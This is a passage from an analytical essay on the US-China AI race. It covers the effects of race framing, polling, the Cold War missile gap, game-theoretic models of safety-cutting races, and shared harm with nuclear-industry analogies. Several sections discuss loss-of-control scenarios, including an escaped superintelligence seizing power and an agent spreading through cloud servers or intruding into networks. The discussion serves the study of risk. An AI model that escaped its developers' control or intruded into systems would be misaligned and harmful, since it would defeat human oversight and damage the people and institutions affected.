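But the effect is probably weaker for governments than for students. The students had a few minutes, small stakes and little information about their partner, so the name was one of the few clues they had about how others would play. Governments have intelligence services, decades of experience with each other and time to argue. The experimenter also gave both players the same name for the game, so a player who heard "Community Game" could assume that the other had heard it too. No neutral party can set a shared label for Washington and Beijing. If American leaders drop the word "race",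 Chinese leaders may suspect a trick, and American hawks may keep using it anyway. The experiment shows that a label can change behaviour while the payoffs stay the same, but it doesn't measure how much a label would change a state's behaviour.

The word "race" may also be milder than critics suppose. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) had people read a short article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. One version described a war against climate change, another a race against it, and a third used no metaphor. The Conversation's *Communicating climate change* reports a sample of 3,000 Americans recruited online. Readers of the "war" version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the "race" version and were more willing to change their own behaviour. Readers of the plain version tended to fall in between, so "race"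 did not alarm people more than plain language did.

The climate result is weak evidence about hostility, because a race against climate change has no human opponent and the researchers asked about urgency, not dislike. In a later article, *War metaphors in public discourse*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2018) concluded that the effects of war metaphors depend closely on context and that blanket judgements about them are misguided. That is a good reason not to apply the climate result to China and AI.

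No published experiment appears to have tested the race frame for AI directly, by telling some people that the United States and China are in an AI race and comparing them with people who were not told this. The closest is a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone, including the control group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The other three groups then each read a different short news article. One said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

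Neither the call to stay ahead nor Hawking's appeal to humanity changed views much. Only the Musk article made a clear difference, lowering support for more investment in military AI by 27%. Every group had read about the arms race, so the survey can't show the effect of the race frame itself. It does suggest that people who already believe in a race respond more to a warning about its dangers than to a call to win it.

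Most respondents didn't see winning and cooperating as opposites. They weakly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. The correlation between the two answers was -0.05, close to zero. Among readers of the Musk article it was -0.12, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*, so the article's warning made respondents only slightly more likely to see the two policies as alternatives.

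### What voters want

More recent polls give a similar picture. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June. 43% said it was extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it was extremely or very important (54% to 34%), and people over 64 were more likely to say so than those under 30 (56% to 26%).

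When pollsters make voters choose between safety rules and staying ahead of China, most choose safety rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports Change Research's April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead, and on those terms more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. Yet in the firm's 2025 poll, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and to slow China down. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll with a similar result, although the group that paid for it represents artists and musicians whose work AI threatens.

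Wanting to beat China doesn't seem to stop Americans from using Chinese technology. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025.

Support for international control is less clear. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers who should manage the risks of advanced AI. More than half of each group chose treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs over national governments or companies. The AI researchers may not be typical of their field, because only 120 of the 8,000 the team contacted agreed to take part.

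*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger comparison between countries, found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Cooperation therefore has less public support in the two countries that matter most than in the other five. This isn't evidence of hostility, because someone who wants Beijing to write China's AI rules may still welcome an agreement with Washington.

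These polls are evidence against the claim that a president who proposes cooperation must look weak. Most American voters would accept strict rules at home, and in the 2018 survey they tended to favour working with China. But a president worries about particular voters. A Republican has to keep the support of a party in which most people consider American leadership very important, and his critics in Congress can hurt him politically without a national majority behind them.

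### The missile gap

During the Cold War, American talk of a missile race went far beyond the facts. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. In November a secret report warned President Eisenhower that the United States could soon be vulnerable to a Soviet missile attack, and its main conclusions leaked to the press. By August 1958 American intelligence believed that the Soviet Union could have 100 long-range missiles in 1960 and 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, attacked the administration for allowing a "missile gap" and used the issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

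In fact the United States was ahead. By September 1961 satellite photographs had led American intelligence to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and later evidence suggests that as few as four were in service. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but for years he couldn't publish them without revealing the flights.

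Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the build-up went ahead. Eisenhower had started the programmes for Minuteman missiles on land and Polaris missiles at sea, and Kennedy expanded both and sped them up. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen in silos and 41 submarines carrying 656 Polaris missiles.

In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union built long-range missiles on a huge scale and passed the American total around 1970. McNamara said in a 1967 speech that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one, and that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

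Khrushchev's boasts clearly made the United States speed up its missile programmes, which backfired on the Soviet Union. The effect of American talk on Moscow is harder to judge. Soviet planners could see hundreds of real missiles, and they would probably have wanted to match the United States whatever Kennedy had said in his campaign. The effect at home is clearer. Once Kennedy had promised to close the gap, cutting the programmes would have hurt him politically, even after he knew that the gap was imaginary.

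Americans may now be making a similar mistake about AI. In Pew Research Center's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% thought the United States was, although the United States spends far more and has much more computing power. Zhang and Dafoe had already found a slight lean towards China in 2018, and GovAI warned that exaggerating Chinese capabilities could worsen tensions. This error should be easier to correct than the one about Soviet missiles, because anyone can try a Chinese chatbot, whereas nobody outside the two governments could count the missiles in 1958. But outsiders can't test companies' most advanced unreleased systems, and rumours about those could lead to exaggerated estimates, as secrecy about missile sites once did.

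### Cooperation in the middle of a race

In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on limits to military AI while Trump kept talking about winning. This is the hardest case for critics of race framing, because it shows that race talk does not make cooperation impossible. They have to make the weaker claim that race talk makes agreements rarer, narrower or more fragile.

That claim is compatible with what happened, since neither country would lose its place in a race by requiring humans to take part in major military operations. A limit on the size or speed of AI development would have that effect, but the November announcement contained no such limit. However, the result would have been the same if the two governments simply distrusted each other and started with something easy, so it does little to support the critics either.

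Trump may also have found it easier to reach the agreement because voters and rivals find it hard to accuse a president of weakness when he talks constantly of winning. Richard Nixon could visit Beijing in 1972 partly because he had spent his career attacking communism. If this explains the agreement, race talk can protect a hawkish president from accusations of weakness when he negotiates, though it would still hurt a successor without his reputation. Beijing may also have discounted the talk because it was watching American chip policy, which had loosened.

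Another possibility is that governments describe what they do as a race because they already fear each other, and that the rhetoric changes little. Some of the timing fits this explanation. Schweinberger found that mentions of "breaking" and "promises" in *New York Times* articles on trade with China rose after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and kept rising as Trump took office and began the trade war. The Pentagon's appeals to technology companies also came after the trade war had started. But Altman was already warning officials of a Chinese AGI project in 2017, when Washington had little sign of one.

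Race talk and hostility probably reinforce each other. Schweinberger's participants changed their opinions after reading a few sentences, while relations between the two countries stayed the same, so the wording itself must have some effect. But the call to stay ahead of China in the 2018 survey had almost no effect. On this evidence, race talk adds modestly to hostility between the two countries, much less than chip controls or a crisis over Taiwan would. It probably does more harm as an argument against regulation at home, because it can work there even if Beijing doesn't react.

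Fear of a race can even lead rivals to negotiate. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, and that August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Musk article in the 2018 survey similarly made people less keen on military AI. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* tested whether imagining a crisis over a Chinese AI breakthrough makes people expect more cooperation, but it had only 42 participants, from an online chat group, so it can't settle the question.

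People who want cooperation can therefore accept that there is a race and argue, as Katzke and Futerman do, that both countries might lose it. But fear is a risky way to bring governments together. The agreements of 1963 came only after the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly gone to war, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

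## How competition changes the risk of losing control

A developer that fears coming second can save time by skipping precautions. It might test a model for one week instead of six, or move its best safety researchers to the next training run. Researchers can't easily measure how often this happens, because companies publish little about the precautions they skip and nobody has yet finished a race to superintelligence. They have therefore mostly used simple mathematical models. They can't use these models to estimate the real chance of disaster, but they can use them to help work out which kinds of race are more dangerous and when a country would do better to hold back.

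### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

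Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Now suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. Call the difference in their capabilities the lead, Δ. The leader would like to take every precaution, but then the follower might overtake it by taking fewer. If the leader chooses s, the follower has to set its own safety just below s − Δ to win. Winning like this is worth about s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its system works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. So the follower cuts corners only if

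s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the follower has no reason to overtake. If the lead (Δ) is at least as large as the enmity (e), the leader can choose full safety.

For example, take a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win by choosing a level just under 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win, so it would choose the lower safety level. To prevent this, the leader has to go down to 0.4, where the follower gets 0.2 either way. The chance of disaster is then 60%.

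| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Halving the enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as doubling the lead, so the model can be used to argue both for reducing hostility and for securing an American lead first. But the two policies can conflict. Suppose the United States doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 by holding China back, and this raises enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety level is still 0.4 and the chance of disaster is still 60%.

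### More rivals and more information

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. The gap between the best two teams tends to shrink as teams join, so the leader can take fewer precautions without falling behind. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams can become more dangerous when they know more about each other.

These results assume that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. If it is low, a mediocre team can win by being reckless. The table shows the chances of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2.

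| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues think AI developers are close to not knowing their own capability, because they know their budgets and staff but not how hard the problem is. In the two-team case, a team that doesn't know its capability gains so little from cutting corners that it takes every precaution. Once teams learn their own capabilities, the weak ones cut corners to compensate. Once they also know each other's, any two with similar capabilities cut corners, even if both are strong.

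Both findings have exceptions. When enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 1, two teams have a 42% chance of disaster if they know everything about each other, compared with 56% if each knows only its own capability. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race slightly safer, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners on safety.

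The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead assume that a better score only improves a country's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on a number they call decisiveness. A country whose score is 0.2 ahead after the deduction for its precautions wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 98% of the time when it is 20.

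In a newer model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and letting both countries see each other's capabilities makes the race safer unless it is very decisive. Countries that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to cut precautions, while countries that discover they are close drop them. When luck plays a large part in the race, the first effect outweighs the second. The older model's warning about information therefore applies mainly to races in which a tiny lead decides the outcome. This supports the case for more openness between the two governments.

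Emery-Xu and colleagues also looked at what happens if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, for example because the loser goes on to use its own system. This makes the race more dangerous. A precaution slows the country that takes it but benefits everyone, so each country relies more on the other to take precautions.

A bigger lead doesn't always reduce the risk either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging country waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, provided that it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report earlier research in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. One plausible reason is that a country that dreads losing and can't hope to catch up safely may gamble on an unsafe system. If so, a large American lead would be safer when relations with China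 were tolerable than in the kind of confrontation people usually cite as the reason for wanting a lead.

### When racing stops paying

In these models, somebody always builds the AI, and the teams decide only how careful to be. Governments could also decide not to build it, depending on how dangerous they think it is.

In this example with invented payoffs, each country gets 70 if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 100 and its rival gets 20, unless there is a disaster, which has probability p and leaves both with nothing. If both race, each gets 50 on average unless there is a disaster, which now has probability q. Usually q is higher than p, because each racer pushes the other to go faster.

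| | Formula | p = 0.1, q = 0.2 | p = 0.4, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| The only racer | 100(1 − p) | 90 | 60 |
| Its restrained rival | 20(1 − p) | 18 | 12 |
| Both race | 50(1 − q) | 40 | 25 |

When the risks are low, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, a country gets 90 by racing and 70 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 40 by racing and 18 by holding back. So both race and get 40, although both would get 70 if they both held back. A promise to hold back is worth little here, because each country gains by breaking it even if the other keeps its word.

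When the risks are high, a country whose rival holds back gets 70 by doing the same and only 60 by racing, so neither wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But if the rival races, racing still gives the better result, 25 rather than 12. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 57% chance that its rival will too. If the risks rise further, to 0.6 for a lone racer and 0.7 for two, a 19% chance is enough.

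Racing may also be fairly safe when one country does it but extremely dangerous when both do. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.7, a country whose rival is racing gets 18 by holding back and 15 by joining in, while a country that races alone still gets 90. This is a game of chicken, in which each country tries to convince the other that it will race no matter what, so that the other gives way. Tough talk about winning would then make sense as a strategy, but it would be disastrous if both countries used it.

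*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely disaster must be before racing alone is worse than holding back. The post sets the value of neither side building superintelligence at zero and compares the gain from winning with the loss from a disaster. If the loss is as large as the gain, the threshold is a 50% chance of disaster. If the loss is nine times as large, the threshold is 10%. According to the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". Anyone who agrees with Amodei and thinks the harm of extinction far outweighs the benefit of winning should see the race as a stag hunt.

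The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that AI is unlike nuclear weapons because building superintelligence and using it are the same act. A country that suffers a nuclear attack can fire back, but a country that held back while its rival secretly built superintelligence couldn't retaliate. The post replies that however bad losing is, it can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, because when its rival holds back, a country compares a payoff of 70 for also holding back with 60 for racing, and neither payoff depends on what the loser gets.

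But Ash's worry greatly increases how much trust the countries need. Suppose losing to a working rival system is worth −100 instead of 20. In the high-risk case, a country that holds back while its rival races now gets −60 instead of 12. The payoff when both race drops from 25 to −5, because each has an even chance of losing. A country would then need to be about 85% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, up from 57%. An agreement would still be possible, but each country would need much better evidence that the other was keeping it.

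### RAND's version of the choice

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a similar model. Two countries each choose between a normal and a faster pace. One of them will build AGI first and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If either chooses the faster pace, both suffer a harm c, which covers accidents, misuse, loss of control and war. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up has a chance x, below one half, of coming first.

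If the rival keeps to the normal pace, a country that speeds up raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from this is larger than the cost:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the left side is 24. A cost of 10 then gives a prisoner's dilemma, while a cost of 30 gives a game in which both countries can stay at the normal pace as long as each expects the other to. Fear of catastrophe is one way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Another is to make second place more attractive, for instance by promising to share the benefits of AGI, which would narrow the gap between A and B. If B rose from 20 to 80, the left side would fall to 6, and a cost of 10 would be enough for the second kind of game.

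The model assumes that the full harm from racing occurs as soon as one country speeds up, so a second country adds nothing to the harm by speeding up too. Each country therefore always has a reason to speed up if its rival does. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. If a second racer makes things much worse, holding back while the rival races can be the better choice, as in the game of chicken above.

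They also consider countries that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning something in the meantime from the AI they already have. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because those earnings then matter more relative to the final prize. In the example with a cost of 10, speeding up brings a net gain of 14 if AGI arrives. If each country sticks to one pace throughout and the chance of AGI is 10% per round, the normal pace is stable once it earns about 1.6 more per round than a country would earn by speeding up alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 14 more. So cooperation gets harder as people come to think AGI is near, which is also when they are most likely to start worrying about losing control of it.

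Each country can also threaten to speed up permanently if the other speeds up once. This threat can keep both at the normal pace, but only if each can detect what the other is doing. Repeated interaction doesn't always help, however. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, begins with a single-round game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated rounds makes the competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the option of striking first. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misalignment and misuse.

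*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly works out how great the harms must be before a moratorium on superintelligence serves both countries' interests. In these models, self-interested countries hold back only if the danger is large compared with the prize. None of the models shows that the danger is this large, because their builders chose the payoffs.

### The self-defeating race

Katzke and Futerman argue that people who want to race must already accept that there is a large danger, because they expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage.

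Competition raises the risk of war. If an American system could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China's leaders would have reason to stop it before it was finished. They might attack data centres or chip factories with cyber weapons or missiles and hope that Washington wouldn't risk a nuclear war in response. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which players who fell behind regularly attacked.

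China might not attack if it didn't grasp what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to beat it. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but such a large project would be hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would mean a close race with no time for safety. Security good enough to stop China from stealing the American system would protect the lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

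Losing control is another danger, because a system that can defeat every army in the world can also defeat the army of the country that built it. The rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would also leave little time for safety work, and control methods that worked on a weaker system might fail on a system thousands of times more capable.

Katzke and Futerman argue that even a system that obeyed its owners could destroy American democracy. Whoever commanded it, perhaps a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. A race would increase this risk because the government would build the system quickly and in secret, leaving Congress and voters little chance to set limits. People who want the United States to win so that democracy survives therefore need a plan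 for what happens afterwards.

Since both countries would face these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think that each would prefer mutual restraint to racing and would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and its restrained rival 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. This is why they believe even unreliable inspections could be enough to sustain restraint.

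The argument is strongest against people like Aschenbrenner, who expect a sudden leap to overwhelming power. It is much weaker against someone who expects AI to bring steady military and economic gains, because that view does not assume a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this and say the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

The danger of war is also less certain than they suggest. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not attack the Soviet project that would end its monopoly. The threat of permanent defeat might make a government bolder, but attacking would still mean risking nuclear war now to avoid a defeat that might never come.

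Their confidence in restraint also depends heavily on the payoffs. One of their examples shows how a government could see the danger clearly and race anyway. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States, outcomes Washington considers equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival would do better to build it. Restraint becomes the better choice only if an agreement lowers the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

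### Whether safety really costs speed

All this assumes that careful developers are slower. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states that countries that care about their relative strength will cut alignment to the lowest level they can get away with if it slows the growth of capability, but have no reason to if it doesn't.

A developer in a race will still take precautions that help it more than they slow it down. For example, a coding agent that deletes its user's files is dangerous and also hard to sell. Haste can also slow a developer down because, as Abraham and colleagues point out, small accidents could cause a public backlash that stalls development. The models concern the other precautions, which are also the most relevant to losing control, such as spending two months looking for hidden goals in a system that already performs well.

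There is some evidence that safety competes with other work for resources. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reporting that OpenAI broke a commitment to give 20% of its computing power to the team working on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded that team in 2024. Other evidence shows only that companies are in a hurry. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI, but people can work longer hours without skipping any tests.

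A different objection is that going slower might not make AI much safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the hope that AI systems will do alignment research, in which case researchers would need capable systems to make progress. That could be true, but a developer with thousands of AI systems that can do research still has to decide what they work on. If it is afraid of losing the race, it will be tempted to assign them to building the next model rather than to alignment, just as it was with its human staff.

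### Companies, presidents and countries

RAND's model treats the United States and China as single players whose companies do what the government decides. But the companies make most of the decisions about precautions. Since they also compete with each other, the number of teams may be closer to five than to two. An agreement between the governments could make the countries less hostile but still leave American companies just as eager to beat each other.

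Armstrong and colleagues suggest that merging teams would usually reduce the risk. A single American project would reduce the number of teams, but it would also look much more like a national bid for dominance and could make China more hostile. In their model, going from five teams to two does little to reduce the risk if enmity rises sharply at the same time. Ordinary safety rules that bind every American company would slow the domestic race without looking like a bid for dominance.

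The people in charge can also have different interests from their countries. The concentration of power that worries Katzke and Futerman is a reason for Americans in general to oppose a race, but it could attract the few who would hold that power. A commenter on the forum post adds that superintelligence might cure ageing. An executive in his sixties might see racing as his chance to live for centuries instead of dying in twenty years, and accept a risk that would be absurd for a country with many generations ahead of it. A model that predicts leaders' behaviour from the national interest may therefore overestimate their restraint.

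### Leaders who misjudge the risk

In the models, everyone knows the odds. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.4 knows that its system has a 40% chance of working. But real developers don't know how well their precautions work on systems more capable than any they have tested.

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had a similar problem. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he privately urged the government to allow more time for calculations and tests. The physicists showed that this was improbable, but some of them worried until after the first test. They went ahead partly because they didn't know how far Germany's bomb program had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. AI developers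 are worse off in one respect, because the physicists could calculate the danger from well-understood laws and nobody has an equivalent theory for superintelligence.

The outcome also depends on whether the two governments agree about the risk. Suppose Washington believes the low-risk column of the invented payoffs and Beijing believes the high-risk column. Washington races because it thinks racing is better whatever Beijing does. Beijing would hold back if Washington did, but it can see that Washington won't, so it races too and expects a payoff of 25 instead of 70. Beijing can't solve this by being more trustworthy, because Washington isn't racing out of distrust. It would have to convince Washington that the danger is real, and Washington might suspect that the warning was a trick to slow it down.

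Competition between companies adds a bias towards optimism. Suppose five equally capable companies each make an honest estimate of how dangerous their next system is. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. The company with the lowest estimate will take the fewest precautions, so it will probably finish first. The first superintelligent system is therefore likely to come from a company that has underestimated the danger, even if the companies' estimates are right on average.

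## Do unsafe AI systems harm every developer?

A developer that underestimates the danger of its own system may hurt its competitors as well as itself. Damage that also falls on competitors is called shared harm, and it is narrower than harm to the public. For example, an AI system that wrongly refuses loans to thousands of people does them serious harm but may not hurt rival developers at all. The case for cooperation depends on rivals losing more from a competitor's failure than they gain from it.

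### How an accident reaches competitors

Some damage crosses borders directly. Fallout from the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, a Soviet nuclear plant, drifted over much of Europe, and some British farmers faced limits on selling their sheep until 2012. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, can reach foreign computers more easily than fallout can reach foreign farms. An agent that spread through the world's cloud servers would disrupt both Amazon's and Alibaba's customers.

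An accident can also turn the public against a whole technology. After the Chernobyl accident, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and by 1990 their government had closed the country's last reactors, although Italian operators had nothing to do with the accident. After an AI disaster, parliaments might restrict every company's models, including those of careful companies.

A system can cause shared harm even if it works as intended, because criminals may steal a closed model or download an open-weight one. The developer can't take the copies back, and attackers can use them against anyone, including other AI companies.

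Accidents could also start a conflict between states. If an American agent broke into a Chinese military network during a training run, Chinese officers would see an intrusion from American servers and might have only hours to decide whether it was an accident or the start of an attack. Chinese retaliation could hurt American companies whose own systems had worked properly. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, the two countries' leaders should hear about it quickly.

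Competitors can gain customers, staff and time when another company's AI system causes an accident. If a company has to withdraw its best model for three months, its rivals can sell theirs to its customers. A government can also use a foreign accident to promote its own country's models as safer.

### From a false accusation to an escape

In 2023 ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped expose a bribery scandal, as one of the culprits. This hurt Hood and embarrassed OpenAI. Other developers lost very little, and one with a more accurate chatbot could have used the story in its advertising. A court ruling against OpenAI might have made every chatbot company liable for such mistakes, but the cost would have been modest.

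It's hard to say which developers would lose if an American agent broke into a hospital in Shanghai and shut down its systems. The company that built the agent would face lawsuits and perhaps a ban. Its American rivals might win its customers, or they might have to take their own agents offline until regulators had tested them. Chinese developers would probably gain at home, because Beijing would have a good reason to keep American agents out. But if Beijing mistook the accident for an attack and retaliated, developers in both countries would lose. So the governments' reactions would matter more to competitors than the damage to the hospital.

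When someone misuses an open-weight model, the effect on developers depends on the scale of the misuse. If criminals use it to write fraudulent emails, companies that sell closed models can point to their tighter control. If the misuse is serious enough for governments to ban open-weight models, those companies gain even more, while everyone who releases models openly loses. If terrorists use it to create a pandemic, every developer loses.

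Of these examples, only a superintelligence that escaped control would definitely harm every developer. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of the international order, but that an escaped superintelligence might take that position instead. No competitor could then win the failed company's customers. Analysts told ABC News, for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that human extinction would devastate both countries, though they disagreed about how likely this is. If the operators regained control in time, some competitors could still gain, as they could after the hospital accident.

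### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there made the same mistake but noticed it in time. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

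The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation, but it hurt utilities that had nothing to do with it. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) reports that in the following years the industry cancelled several planned plants and the authorities tightened safety rules. Every utility now had a strong interest in how well the others ran their plants. In December 1979, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

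INPO collects reports of faults and near misses and warns other plants about them. It also sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare at a yearly meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. Bad grades also cost money, because the insurer that the utilities jointly own considers them when setting premiums.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulator, as a surprising success. The title refers to the risk the utilities share, since a bad accident at the worst-run plant could ruin all of them. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the law also requires the owners of other large American reactors to contribute. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the United States moved towards this system and away from a government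 guarantee because companies may take less care if they expect taxpayers to rescue them.

However, INPO didn't succeed through persuasion alone. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism helped to force out the utility's leaders only after the shutdown.

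Chernobyl showed again, on a larger scale, the danger of not sharing information. In 1983 Soviet engineers testing a reactor in Lithuania found that lowering the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The operators of the same type of reactor at Chernobyl apparently didn't know this when they pressed the emergency button in April 1986.

In May 1989, nuclear plant operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Lord Marshall, who ran England's state electricity generator, led the effort. Members share reports of accidents and near misses, so when a part fails in France, an engineer in Ukraine can check the same type of part there. They also compare figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and send experts to review each other's plants. They keep the reviews confidential,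 which makes it easier to admit mistakes.

Nuclear plant operators review one another's safety through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) because an accident at any plant threatens the others. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences notes that the public reaction to a serious nuclear accident anywhere would affect the prospects for nuclear power everywhere. But WANO can't fine its members or close their plants, and its reviews were voluntary at first. Three reactors melted down at Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011 even though the plant's operator was a member.

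WANO shows that operators in rival countries can share safety lessons while their governments aim nuclear missiles at each other. But sharing was easier for them than it would be for AI developers, because they hardly competed. Most American utilities had regional monopolies, so a plant in Ohio couldn't take customers from one in Pennsylvania, and American and Soviet plants served different customers. Helping another operator avoid an accident therefore cost them almost nothing in sales.

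### What happens to competitors' shares

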